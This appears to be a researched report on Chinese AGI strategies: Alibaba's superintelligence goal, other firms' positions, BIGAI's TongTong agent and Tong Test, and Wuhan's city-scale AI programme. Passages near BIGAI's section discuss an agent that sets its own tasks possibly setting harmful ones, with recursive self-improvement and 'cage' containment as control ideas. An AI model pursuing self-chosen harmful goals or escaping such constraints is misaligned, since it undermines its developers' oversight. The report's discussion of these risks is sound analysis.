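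Wu also thinks that the "super AI cloud" will be the next computer. If each person has dozens or even hundreds of agents working around the clock, he argued, only data centres with millions of processors could run them. He thought the world might end up with just five or six such clouds, and Alibaba intends to own one.

Wu could have given this half of the speech, the case for the cloud, without mentioning ASI, because it doesn't depend on AI reaching the third stage. If AI never got past the second stage, companies would still run agents, agents would still consume tokens, and somebody would still rent out the processors.

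Wu also held the conclusion before he announced the goal. On the February 2025 earnings call, he described AI as the electricity of the future and cloud computing as the grid, according to *Alibaba’s Core Businesses Reignite Growth as AI Strategy Delivers Strong Results* on Alizila, the company's own news site. KrASIA notes that Alibaba Cloud had by then been calling itself the "water and electricity" of the digital world for about 16 years. In AllMind's machine transcript of a later call, *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, Wu explained to investors why the market for companies like Alibaba would grow exponentially, citing "the dawn of the AI agent era", which belongs to the second stage.

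Alibaba's reasons for giving models away also make sense without ASI. Wu wants Qwen, its family of models, to become the Android of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use the basic Android software free and makes money elsewhere, as Alibaba can from computing. *阿里雲劍指2026* ("Alibaba Cloud sets its sights on 2026"; 陳, 2026) relays a Chinese report that 70% of the customers who pay to use Alibaba's models also rent graphics processors from it. Moonshot, which is pursuing AGI itself, trains its main models on Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba will have been paid for computing power even if Moonshot reaches AGI first.

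According to figures from the research firm Omdia, quoted by KrASIA, Alibaba Cloud held 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined. Alibaba Cloud aimed to win 80% of the market's growth in 2026. It therefore gains from any forecast that makes customers buy more computing.

Some of Wu's claims about the cloud are weak even as business forecasts. He didn't show how he arrived at five or six platforms, and his comparison with electricity undermines that figure, since thousands of companies supply the world's power. He also predicted that models would run on every sort of device and remember their users, but people need data centres less as the models on their phones improve. Wu had apparently considered this in February, when he estimated that cloud networks would generate over 90% of tokens because large models run most efficiently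 there, according to Dolphin Research's notes of the call.

### Why he named it anyway

If the business case doesn't depend on ASI, Wu must have had other reasons for building a speech around it. One is probably that he believes what he said. In February he had told analysts that today's uses of AI, such as search and content creation, had all come from extending the limits of machine intelligence, and that Alibaba wanted to keep extending them to create more uses. On this view, a company can profit from pursuing AGI or ASI without reaching it.

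Belief in ASI also justifies building ahead of demand. Wu called Alibaba's plans "saturation investment" that would help bring about the era of ASI. A cloud company that forecast only a steady rise in office agents would find it harder to defend such large spending. A year later Wu needed this argument less, because he could say that demand already far exceeded Alibaba's supply (Khaleej Times, *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%*, 2026).

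Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose by more than 9% during trading on the day of the speech, to their highest level since October 2021. Wu also promised that morning to spend more on AI, and nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to that promise and how much to the goal of superintelligence.

The political mood had also changed. The writer afraw, who attended the conference, argued in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) that no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before. After Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities halted the share listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, and a wider campaign against internet companies followed. Executives learned to talk about compliance and helping industry instead of grand visions of the future. In afraw's account, the models DeepSeek released in late 2024 made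 it respectable again to talk about ambitious goals. The essay also describes a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly use the word AGI without believing in it. Wu's speech is a reason to doubt that this is true of everyone, though it is only one executive's speech.

### Alibaba's definitions from 2025 to 2026

Wu described AGI differently over the year, and English reports changed his wording further. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying on the 20 February 2025 call that Alibaba's "first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI". According to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI*, his standard for AGI was 80% of human capabilities, which he attributed to studies of the subject. He valued AGI by comparing it with the world's wages, including pay for both physical and mental labour. Taken literally, the February standard may therefore require robots.

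In September, Wu defined AGI as a system with humans' general cognitive ability, which covers only mental work. He no longer used the 80% figure to define AGI, and instead said that AGI would free people from 80% of their routine work. The news report *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (Zhang, 2025) changed this to 80% of existing jobs. These claims are very different. If half of an accountant's work is routine, a machine that takes over 80% of the routine part does 40% of her work, and she still has a job.

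On 7 November 2025, Wu spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He kept the three stages but renamed the second as the transition towards AGI and the third as the realisation of ASI. This placed AGI at the end of the second stage, which the September speech had left unclear. He said the industry was "at its very beginning" and that surpassing humans "remains far in the future", according to the transcript in Zhang (2025), *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. The introduction above the transcript gives almost the opposite impression, because it has Wu calling AGI "a present reality".

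Wu sounded much more cautious in Wuzhen than at Apsara in Hangzhou, where he said the path to ASI was "becoming clearer before our eyes". The two statements are compatible, since a path can be clear and still be long. The audiences also differed. At Apsara he was addressing developers and customers. In Wuzhen he opened with the government's "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy by 2035, and spent several minutes on the elderly, disabled people and rural schools.

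ASI was still Alibaba's goal at the next Apsara conference, which opened on 22 September 2026. Wu said the path to it was gradually becoming clear, according to UDN's *與輝達競爭！阿里發布號稱性能最強AI晶片「真武V900」* (2026) ("Competing with Nvidia, Alibaba releases what it calls the most powerful AI chip"). The same article contrasts this with the United States, where Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for slower development of the most advanced AI.

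Wu was more specific about the path this time. According to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ("For machine thinking at 1,000 times the human level, Alibaba is preparing to do three things") (李, 2026), he named recursive self-improvement as the way to superintelligence, with a model finding its own weaknesses from real feedback, designing experiments, making training data and judging the results. In his 2025 account, this was half of the third stage. Alibaba said that its current model, Qwen3.8-Max, had already completed 33 rounds of such work. If that counts as self-iteration, part of the third stage has started before the second has produced AGI, and the stages are better read as overlapping trends than as a sequence.

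Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Wu said that besides a clever brain, AI needs to understand sound, images, expressions and movement, and to align with human culture, taste and values. Unlike Liang, he did not say that sight and hearing should wait until a model can learn continually.

The most quoted number from the 2026 speech instead compares how much thinking machines and people do. Wu estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and predicted that they would one day do more than 1,000 times as much as people, an increase of over 30,000 times. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) ("Alibaba CEO: machines will take on 99.9% of thinking in future"), he also said that machines would do 99.9% of all thinking. This is the same prediction expressed as a share, since 1,000 parts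 out of 1,001 is 99.9%. He cited physical work as a precedent, saying that machines already do 99.9% of it.

Nobody can check the 3% or conclude much from the 1,000, because there is no agreed unit for adding up a person's thoughts and a model's tokens. Even if both figures are right, they measure only the quantity of thinking. A billion copies of a mediocre assistant could do a thousand times as much thinking as humanity without having any idea that a person couldn't have. ITHome's *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设* (2026) ("Alibaba's Wu Yongming: all-out investment in AI infrastructure") reports that Wu also talked about quality, saying that top-level thinking would turn from a luxury into a commodity and that each specialised field could have a million AI scientists and experts. But the headline figure, unlike the 2025 definition of ASI, would suit a company that sells model output by the token.

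Wu told the same audience that machine intelligence is not a replacement for human intelligence. He said that painting survived the camera and became more adventurous, and that people freed from heavy labour took up sport. This is hard to reconcile with February 2025, when he defined AGI by its ability to replace or achieve most human capabilities and compared its value to the world's wages. He may mean that people will find other things to do. His examples show that people can keep doing an activity after it loses its economic use, but not that they will keep their salaries.

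### Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

Tencent's clearest statement about AGI comes from its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. He told a company event in Beijing in 2026 that his "personal goal" was to see a long-term organisation for AGI set up in China, according to NDTV, citing CNBC. He said this would take basic research, product development and exploration at the frontier, but he didn't define AGI. City officials took part in the event and a Tencent Cloud executive shared the stage, so the company was evidently comfortable with the ambition, but that doesn't make it Tencent's corporate goal in the way ASI is Alibaba's.

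At the January 2026 summit, Yao had said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable, according to ChinaTalk. A "long-term" organisation is a natural response to that complaint because it can wait years for a result.

Yao also suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller, more efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably. Alibaba, by contrast, is about to train some of the largest models yet planned in China. These positions are largely compatible, because Yao was talking about how to compete in a market he thinks could be worth trillions of dollars and didn't claim that small models would lead to AGI. Revenue from cheap models that answer customers' questions could, however, fund research that might. Small models would also suit Tencent, which KrASIA describes as applying AI to its existing businesses first. WeChat is so large that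 Tencent has good reason to care what each answer costs.

ByteDance does its AGI research in a group called Seed. In early 2025 the group started Seed Edge, a programme for research whose results are uncertain and may take years. At about the same time Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, moved from California to lead research at Seed. ByteDance's arrangement resembles the one Yao wants, in which long-term work is protected from the next product launch. It gives less indication of what the company thinks AGI will look like than the speech by Alibaba's Wu.

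ByteDance also sells AI differently from Alibaba. KrASIA compares ByteDance's approach with Apple's iPhone software, where one company controls everything from the operating system to the applications. ByteDance prefers to perfect closed models before releasing some openly, while Alibaba releases models widely and hopes others will build on them. Both strategies would work for AI that stays well short of AGI, so neither is much evidence of how close a company thinks AGI is.

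Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has been the sceptic of the group. He said at the VivaTech fair in Paris in May 2024 that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI, by which he meant AI as smart as a human in every respect, and that nobody knew how to reach that level. His definition is more demanding than Wu's 80% of human capabilities, which explains part of their disagreement. But Wu also called AGI inevitable under a definition close to Li's, human-level general cognition, so they disagreed about the technology too.

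However, Li spoke sixteen months before Wu, when OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model and agents could do very little. Though his remark is good evidence of what he thought in 2024, it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. Baidu, like Alibaba, sells cloud computing and makes its own AI chips, so it could have used the same argument about tokens and electricity. Evidently a chief executive can sell cloud computing without predicting AGI, which is slight evidence that Wu was sincere.

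## How does the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence propose to reach AGI?

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) proposes to build an agent with motives of its own and a designed way of thinking, and to let it learn many tasks from few examples, roughly as a child does. Its founder, Zhu Song-Chun, calls this approach "small data, big task". Zhu thinks LLMs, which DeepSeek and Alibaba start from and try to extend, are the wrong foundation because they imitate what people have written and have no goals of their own. BIGAI has produced a mathematical framework for such agents, a test of general intelligence, and a virtual child named TongTong. The framework is broad enough to describe almost any agent, and the claim that TongTong has the mind of a small child rests on BIGAI's own test.

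### From big data to small data

Zhu was put off AI when he first encountered it as a student at the University of Science and Technology of China in the late 1980s. In *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, a long essay from his years in Los Angeles, he recalls taking a graduate course that covered little beyond symbolic reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from logical statements written by people. Computer vision appealed to him more, and he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to studying vision and the brain.

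Zhu helped to make computer vision statistical while at Harvard, Brown and, from 2002, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Instead of writing rules for what a chair looks like, researchers had programs estimate from examples the most probable interpretation of an image. A paper of his on parsing images won the Marr Prize, then the field's highest award, in 2003. In 2005 he created what he regards as the first large collection of annotated images, according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) ("*Science* magazine reports a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough"), the text of a feature that the institute supported. Zhu now criticises the statistical method he helped to invent, and ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference, says he has advocated a different one since 2010.

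Zhu complained that each big dataset serves one small task. A program trained on a million labelled photographs might name the objects in a picture, but it would need another dataset to learn which of them is about to fall over. A 2015 robotics contest sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, strengthened his view. Zhu watched robots drive a car, open a door and close a valve in a mock disaster, and was impressed until he learned that students were steering them by remote control. The teams had practised the scenario in advance, and an error of one centimetre could make a robot miss a door handle. He concluded that the robots lacked common sense, by which he means the basic knowledge that lets a person see one example and apply its principle elsewhere. He proposed giving one system a large number of tasks, so that what it learns from one helps with the others.

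Zhu returned to China in September 2020 to found BIGAI, and also took posts at Peking University and Tsinghua University, according to the institute's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI"). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the state backed BIGAI, which recruited some 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. Several had trained under US government programmes. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite between 1964 and 1970.

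### The crow and the parrot

Zhu explains what he wants from AI with an example from Japan, where people have seen carrion crows use cars as nutcrackers since the 1990s. In his telling, a crow finds a nut it can't open. It drops the nut from a height several times without success, then puts it on a road, where a car crushes the shell but the food is left in traffic. The crow watches a junction where cars sometimes stop, moves to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, and drops a nut there. After a car cracks it and the lights stop the traffic, the crow walks over and eats.

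To do this, the crow has to understand some physics: a fall won't break the shell, but a car's weight will, and the same weight would kill a crow. It has to infer that the lights cause the cars to stop, so it can expect more safe moments at this crossing and at others. It also has to weigh its goals, because hunger makes the nut worth some trouble but not worth dying for. Nobody gives the crow labelled examples of safe and unsafe crossings, and it can't learn about traffic by trial and error because a mistake could kill it.

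Zhu compared the chatbots of the time to parrots. A parrot says "Hello" because it has heard people answer the telephone, but it doesn't know what the word means, and it can't say "goodbye" until it has heard that hundreds of times too. He accepted that parrots are commercially useful and shouldn't be discarded. But a crow can do something parrots can't, with a brain that runs on only 0.1–0.2 watts, and Zhu takes this as proof that a solution exists.

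The example doesn't show how much the crow has inferred, because a crow that had learned only "go down when the cars are still" would behave exactly like one that understood traffic lights. Zhu also says that the crow goes through no learning cycle, but his own account includes repeated failed drops and "gentle trial and error".

Evolution is a more serious difficulty, and Zhu raises it himself when he asks whether millions of years of it amount to big data. Small data is enough for a crow because it hatches with a brain, a body and drives that evolution has already fitted to finding food. BIGAI has to design what the crow inherits, and most of the institute's theory is about what to build in.

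### What a camera can't see

*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) sets out what a system would need to know to be more like the crow. (The first author is Yixin Zhu; Song-Chun Zhu is the last of the twelve.) The paper begins with a picture of a room containing a person, a kettle, an upside-down ketchup bottle and a dog. An ordinary vision program lists these objects and their positions. The paper names five further things that people grasp immediately, though none of them appears in the pixels.

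*Functionality* is what an object is for. A kettle holds and pours liquid, so there is probably water inside it. *Physics* rules out a dog hanging in the air, so there must be something under it, in this case a glass table that is very hard to see. *Causality* connects actions with changes, such as tipping the kettle and filling the cup. A changeable state, such as whether the cup is empty or full, is called a *fluent*. *Intent* explains why the ketchup bottle is upside down. Somebody turned it over so that gravity would bring the sauce down. *Utility* is what people value, which an observer can estimate by assuming that they choose sensibly. The bottle's owner, for example, evidently thinks a quicker squeeze at the next meal is worth the bother of balancing it.

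Zhu and colleagues call these five the "dark matter" of vision, after the invisible matter that physicists infer from its effects. They consider something darker the harder it is to recognise by its appearance. A face is easy to recognise this way, a chair is harder because chairs vary so much, and the water in a closed kettle can't be seen at all.

This is also their argument for small data. Kitchens look very different from one another, but gravity, kettles and thirst work the same way in all of them. A system that learns about these should need fewer examples than one that learns from appearances, and what it learns in one kitchen should hold in the next. They cite an experiment by Edmonds and others, who put people and programs into virtual escape rooms where pushing certain levers unlocked a door. Players had to find every way out, so they had to work out how the levers depended on each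 other. They then faced a new room with a related arrangement. People carried over what they had learned, but the reinforcement-learning programs of the time did not.

The experiment shows that those programs lacked an important ability, but a much larger network trained on much more data might acquire it without a designer building it in.

### An agent as a point in a space

Zhu's group has since turned these ideas into a general description of agents. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026, with Zhu as last author) describes any agent by its cognitive architecture C, its skills U and its values V. An agent is a point in the space of all possible combinations of these three, and its life is a path through that space.

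The skills form a set, U = {u₁, u₂, …, uₙ}. Each skill, called a potential function, takes a scene x and returns a signal, such as the name of an object or a movement. A skill counts as active only if its accuracy is above some threshold. Its parameters change with training, so the agent has a different Uₜ at each time t.

V is a set of value functions, one for each need, such as health, wealth or peace. The authors arrange them in levels. V₀ contains an individual's own needs, such as safety and a full stomach. V₊ adds relations with others, such as reputation and responsibility, and V₊₊ adds collective values. The authors' examples of collective values are democracy, civilisation and the rule of law, all on the Communist Party's list of core socialist values. An agent moves up a level when it has largely satisfied the needs below.

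C decides which values and skills to use. It represents a scene as a *parse graph*, a network whose nodes are things and whose links are relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". In slightly simplified notation, it has four parts:

| Part of C | Definition | A hungry agent in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Value selection | V′ = f(V; θ), where θ is the agent's profile | Food matters more than comfort |
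| Skill selection | U′ = g(U, V′, x) | Vision to find food, language to read a recipe, movement to open the refrigerator |
| Understanding | PG = h(x, U′) | A graph of the kitchen as it is |
| Planning | PG* = k(x, U′, V′) | A graph of the kitchen with a cooked meal in it |

A task is a path from the present graph, PG, to the desired one, PG*. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This is standard reinforcement learning, except that the agent derives the task from its values, where normally an engineer would specify it.

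He and colleagues define AGI as the process of learning in this space, without requiring any level of performance. Their running example is a monkey, which also learns skills, follows values and traces a path through C, U and V. They reserve the name "Tong Agent" for an agent whose C, U and V have reached human level, which is much closer to what other people mean by AGI.

They also define two kinds of completeness. A system is *cognitively complete* for a scene if, for every parse graph a person might reasonably form of the scene, some setting of the system's parameters produces that graph. It is *task complete* if it can find every future graph that would increase its values, and a path to each. No person could do that even for an ordinary kitchen, so task completeness would be a poor test of human-level intelligence.

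The paper's most mathematical part is about when an agent stops developing. The paper calls this the "stopping problem", by analogy with the question of whether a computer program will ever halt. A monkey may stop because it can't acquire further skills (it will never fly), because it values nothing beyond food, safety and mating, or because its architecture can't organise anything more. Skills (U) converge if Uₜ approaches a fixed limit as time t grows, and the same applies to architecture (C) and values (V). The equation for the agent's development is d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t), which means that its present state and the time determine how it changes.

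They prove results for some simple choices of Evo. In the linear case, d(C, U, V)/dt = A(C, U, V), where A is a symmetric matrix, and the agent settles down if all the eigenvalues of A are negative. That is correct, but the agent settles at zero in every coordinate, which would be a strange outcome of learning. In another case, the agent moves downhill on an "energy" F, so that F never rises. They don't say what F would be for any real agent, so nobody can yet use the result to predict what a child or a robot will learn.

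The framework is better understood as a vocabulary than as a tested theory. He and colleagues report no experiment. They fit existing methods into it easily, with image classification as a skill in U and reinforcement learning as part of C, but a scheme that accommodates every method can't show that one of them is better. They suggest building the understanding module by combining an object detector with a graph neural network and training both on large labelled datasets. Zhu set out to avoid relying on large datasets, though in this case the data might serve many tasks instead of one.

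### TongTong

In 2024, BIGAI presented its prototype, TongTong, as the world's first general intelligent agent. TongTong is a virtual girl who looks three or four years old and inhabits simulated surroundings where objects behave roughly as real ones do. Yan (2024), in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure*, reports that BIGAI trained TongTong with its own tools, TongOS and TongPL. According to BIGAI's *About Us*, TongOS handles perception and task planning, while TongPL is meant to be a programming language for describing tasks, actions, values and uncertainty.

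TongTong's basic drives are hunger, boredom, thirst, fatigue and sleepiness, according to a passage quoted in *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*, a thread on a forum for another brain-inspired AI project. The state of these drives affects how TongTong approaches a task. They belong to V₀, the level of a creature's own needs, but Zhu claims TongTong also has some social ability. In the Beijing government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024), he says it understands people's intentions as well as their words and offers help when they are busy.

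The institute released version 3.0 of TongTong on 29 March 2026. 何 (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of TongTong, the world's first general intelligent agent, appears"), describes the agent's training ground, an "AI town" (AI小镇) with more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and a city-sized outdoor area. A central learning process sends learning tasks to TongTong's separate modules. The agent can also search the web, read books and watch videos on its own initiative.

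BIGAI says that TongTong 3.0 keeps its values consistent through a long conversation and shows its reasoning at every step. One of its engineers said that this fundamentally avoids the hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, of traditional large models. Visible reasoning helps a developer find a mistake, but it doesn't prevent one. If the vision module mistakes salt for sugar, the agent can still produce a fully traceable cake recipe with the wrong ingredient.

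BIGAI assessed TongTong's mental age with its own Tong Test. Zhu told the ICLR conference in 2025 that the test had placed the agent level with a child of three to four, which is also the age the character appears to be. The age claimed for version 3.0 is five to six, and 何 names no outside examiner. A single age only roughly describes an agent with such uneven abilities, since few five-year-olds can research a subject on the web, but most can tie a knot or comfort a crying friend without a special module.

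### The Tong Test

*Tong* (通) is the first character of the Chinese word for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose the test as a replacement for the Turing test, which they consider unsuitable because it gives only a pass or a fail, depends on the judge's knowledge and tests only language. MiniMax's version of the Turing test, which covers pictures, video and sound, would address only the last objection.

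The institute's researchers want to test agents through "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions", or DEPSI. The tests would take place in a simulated 3D world with physical laws and other characters, and human testers could enter it with virtual-reality equipment. The researchers expect an AGI in this world to handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, share human values, understand cause and effect, and have a real or virtual body.

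A task is a pair, T = (φ₀, φ₁), where φ₀ is a set of acceptable starting states and φ₁ is a set of acceptable final states. Each set has the form {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}, meaning all states s of the world in which k chosen features have the required values. If the feature is the amount of water in a cup, the task might be to get from "empty" to "full", and it doesn't matter where the agent stands at the end. The platform can generate unlimited tasks by combining objects and features. The institute's researchers consider this important because they argue that no fixed number of tasks is enough to make a system general. If 100 tasks aren't enough, neither are 101. They accept that an actual examination can only use a sample.

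The test measures five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels of increasing difficulty, based partly on the milestones of infant development. Values also have five levels, from physical needs and survival, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent's level in each dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete, so its result is a list of six numbers.

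The tests of values are the most original part. The examiner gives no instruction and watches what the agent does. In one test, a cup stands too near the edge of a table, and an agent that values safety should move it. In others, a baby cries on the floor, a hundred-dollar bill lies beside some spilled coffee, or a small child asks for sharp scissors. Most AI benchmarks state the task, so they can't test whether a system would notice that something needs doing.

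A program's behaviour doesn't reliably show its motives. One with the rule "move cups away from edges" would pass the cup test without caring about anybody's safety. Each examination uses newly generated scenes, so a program can't pass by memorising answers, but it could still pass by following a sufficiently general rule.

Other features of the design make scores hard to compare with a child's. If a system lacks an ability, the platform can supply it from a built-in library, so part of the performance then comes from the library. Movement is a similar problem. *TongSIM* (2025), which presents the institute's simulator, lists pouring liquids, mopping and cutting food among the simulator's supported actions. A toddler takes a long time to learn to pour without spilling, whereas an agent can call up a pouring action without learning that skill.

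Peng, He and Xie (2026) have since extended the scheme in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*. After testing general ability, they test whether an agent can teach itself a specialised field, and then whether it can apply what it knows in real surroundings. They also tested large models and found them well behind human children. That result may be sound, but the framework measures what its designers had long said LLMs lack. Beijing's market regulator has also issued a municipal standard for testing AGI's visual cognition in the home, in force since 1 September 2026.

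An agent that sets its own tasks can set harmful ones, so Peng, Han and colleagues want separate systems, independent of the agent's values, to constrain what it does. In 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Zhu how people could keep AGI in check. Zhu said he would start agents in a "cage", as engineers do with robots, and expand their abilities and values as they prove safe. He also thinks people can better control an agent whose architecture they have written down explicitly. That is a reasonable advantage to claim over an LLM, whose workings are hard to interpret. But in the C, U, V framework, the agent's values keep developing with experience, so its developers would have to keep checking them.

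### Are LLMs still parrots?

In the 2025 feature, Zhu said that today's popular AI models "are not truly intelligent", and compared them to parrots and AGI to a crow. He doesn't think large datasets and particular machine-learning models will be enough to produce real intelligence. Peng, Han and colleagues wrote in 2024 that LLMs were statistical models confined to language and couldn't generate tasks from values of their own. He and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models such as ChatGPT learn from people whose values conflict, so their answers may reflect mistaken or contradictory values. They proposed that developers specify the values in advance.

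In a January 2025 interview, summarised in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu also criticised a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which big data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries can't overcome. He thinks this belief discourages investment elsewhere, raises the share prices of American technology companies and attracts foreign capital, which then funds the American lead in AI. He argued that China should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and small data.

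Zhu may well be right about who benefits from the American account of chips, but the account could still be true, and an institute that needs few chips benefits from rejecting it. DeepSeek released its R1 model later the same month, and the 2025 feature calls it a welcome development for Zhu. R1 showed that a Chinese company could compete with much less computing power than people had assumed, which is evidence against the American account. But R1 is an LLM that learned from trillions of words, so its success is not evidence for Zhu's small-data approach.

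The best reply to the parrot comparison comes from tests that LLMs can't pass by repeating what they have read. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small abstract games. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, much as in Edmonds's escape rooms. Human testers could solve all the games, but when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. That score made Zhu's comparison look very plausible at the time.

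Six months later it looked much worse. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is fairer for comparing it with other models. Both scores are far too high for a system that can only repeat, unless OpenAI had trained the model on games so similar that it had little left to discover.

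This progress counters part of Zhu's argument. He wrote in his essay that a "parrot" model can do only the task it was trained for, which no longer describes the best LLMs. They can apparently infer hidden rules from a few observations, which was the crow's most impressive achievement.

An LLM is trained on an enormous amount of text before it plays the game, and ARC-AGI-3 scores don't account for that training. Zhu could fairly object that this isn't small data. But the crow also comes to the crossing after a very long evolution, and if that doesn't count against the crow, it is hard to see why pre-training should count against the model. The comparison should then be between what each can learn afterwards, and LLMs have improved quickly at that.

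The benchmark doesn't test much of what BIGAI cares about. Its games contain no kettles, falling cups or other people with their own beliefs. The player has to discover the goal, but the designer chose it, and the game ends when the player reaches it. A perfect score wouldn't show whether a system left alone in a house would notice a crying baby, or remember next month what it learned today. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The result therefore weakens Zhu's argument about learning much more than his argument about motives.

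### Outside evidence, and the LLMs inside BIGAI

The organisers of Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum chose TongTong as one of ten major achievements in 2024, and the city government mentioned it in its annual work report. This recognition did not involve reproducing any results. To confirm the claim about mental age, an outside laboratory would have to run the same agent through the same tasks, preferably with real children as a comparison and with examiners who did not help build the agent or the test.

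The group's narrower research is easier for others to check. The database dblp lists 2025 papers by Zhu and his colleagues on planning for mobile robots and on reinforcement learning, published in established journals and conference proceedings. Reviewers will have examined these papers, but that isn't the same as replicating the results. In May 2024, the laboratory that BIGAI runs jointly with Peking University announced on its results page that a small-sample method from Zhu's team had scored above high-IQ levels on an intelligence test. Such a result would support the idea that a system can learn one kind of puzzle from few examples, but it wouldn't show that the whole C, U, V architecture works.

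The writer in the forum thread objects to the architecture itself, arguing that Zhu is trying to "hardcode" a mind and that the result is old-fashioned AI presented as new. The objection has some merit, since BIGAI's designers choose the modules and the initial drives, and Zhu was disappointed by hand-written reasoning as a student. But the functions inside the modules can be neural networks that learn. BIGAI is betting that its designers have chosen the right modules, which evolution had a long time to get right.

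BIGAI now works with large models. CSET described the institute as having chosen not to pursue them, but that description refers to building giant models like OpenAI's and does not rule out using other organizations' models. In TongSIM, a mixture of fixed rules and LLMs controls the background characters. Zhu co-authored a 2025 paper on teaching small LLMs to reflect on their own answers, and another on evaluating the values of LLMs. His laboratory also produced LooGLE, a long-document test. Several models scored below 40% on its questions that required connecting distant passages.

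The clearest example is *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), which describes a household agent in a version of the same simulator, with 94 objects and a fixed list of actions. The agent has seven value dimensions, derived from a psychologist's list of basic human values. The designers left out power and tradition because an agent alone in a home has nobody to dominate and no community whose customs it could follow. The values are meant to make the agent act without instructions, as Zhu wants, but its modules use LLMs.

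This is consistent with the C, U, V framework, where a skill can be any function that learns, including an LLM. But it weakens the slogan, because an agent that gets its knowledge of kettles and kitchens from an LLM is relying on big data that somebody else collected. Zhu's remaining disagreement with the LLM companies is then about what should control the agent. He wants a designed system of values that uses a language model as one of its skills, while they train a language model to pursue the goals people give it.

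## What other routes to AGI do Chinese institutes propose?

Besides BIGAI, several Chinese institutes are trying to reach AGI by means other than training ever larger language models. A programme in Wuhan deploys AI across a whole city, with the aim of having it learn from what people do there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences builds networks that signal in pulses, as brain cells do, and a group at Tsinghua University wants to combine written knowledge with learning from data. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory still use large models but pursue a different goal with them. Analysts at CSET conclude that the Chinese state is in effect backing several approaches in case some fail. That is broadly right, but the alternatives look small beside China's large models, and several depend on large models themselves.

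### Wuhan

The Wuhan programme began as two projects in the same development zone, according to *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025). In May 2021 the academy's Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a platform that would supply AI to the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University opened an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), with Wuhan as the test bed. Zhu Song-Chun is the institute's chief scientist.

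Both projects assume that an AI can learn things from real activity that it can't learn from the web. For example, if factory staff correct the mistakes of a model that spots faulty parts, their corrections contain knowledge that nobody has put online. The developers expect general intelligence to emerge if the AI takes part in enough of the city's life. A smarter AI would then do each job better and learn more from it.

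The simulator is a virtual 3D society whose inhabitants have values and respond to one another. It draws on data about individuals, groups and public services. Zhu says it will let social scientists repeat experiments, which they can rarely do in a real city, and officials could test a policy on the virtual population first. He described version 1.0 in October 2024. In March 2025, Chen Shuo, who runs a laboratory at BIGAI, said the virtual society contained millions of people.

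The industrial project has found users. Wuhan's AI computing centre opened in 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). It had 270 users in March 2023, and by September 2024 it had a capacity of 400 petaflops and served 300 companies. These figures measure demand for computing, but they don't show whether any AI in Wuhan has become more general, and Hannas and colleagues give no test result that would.

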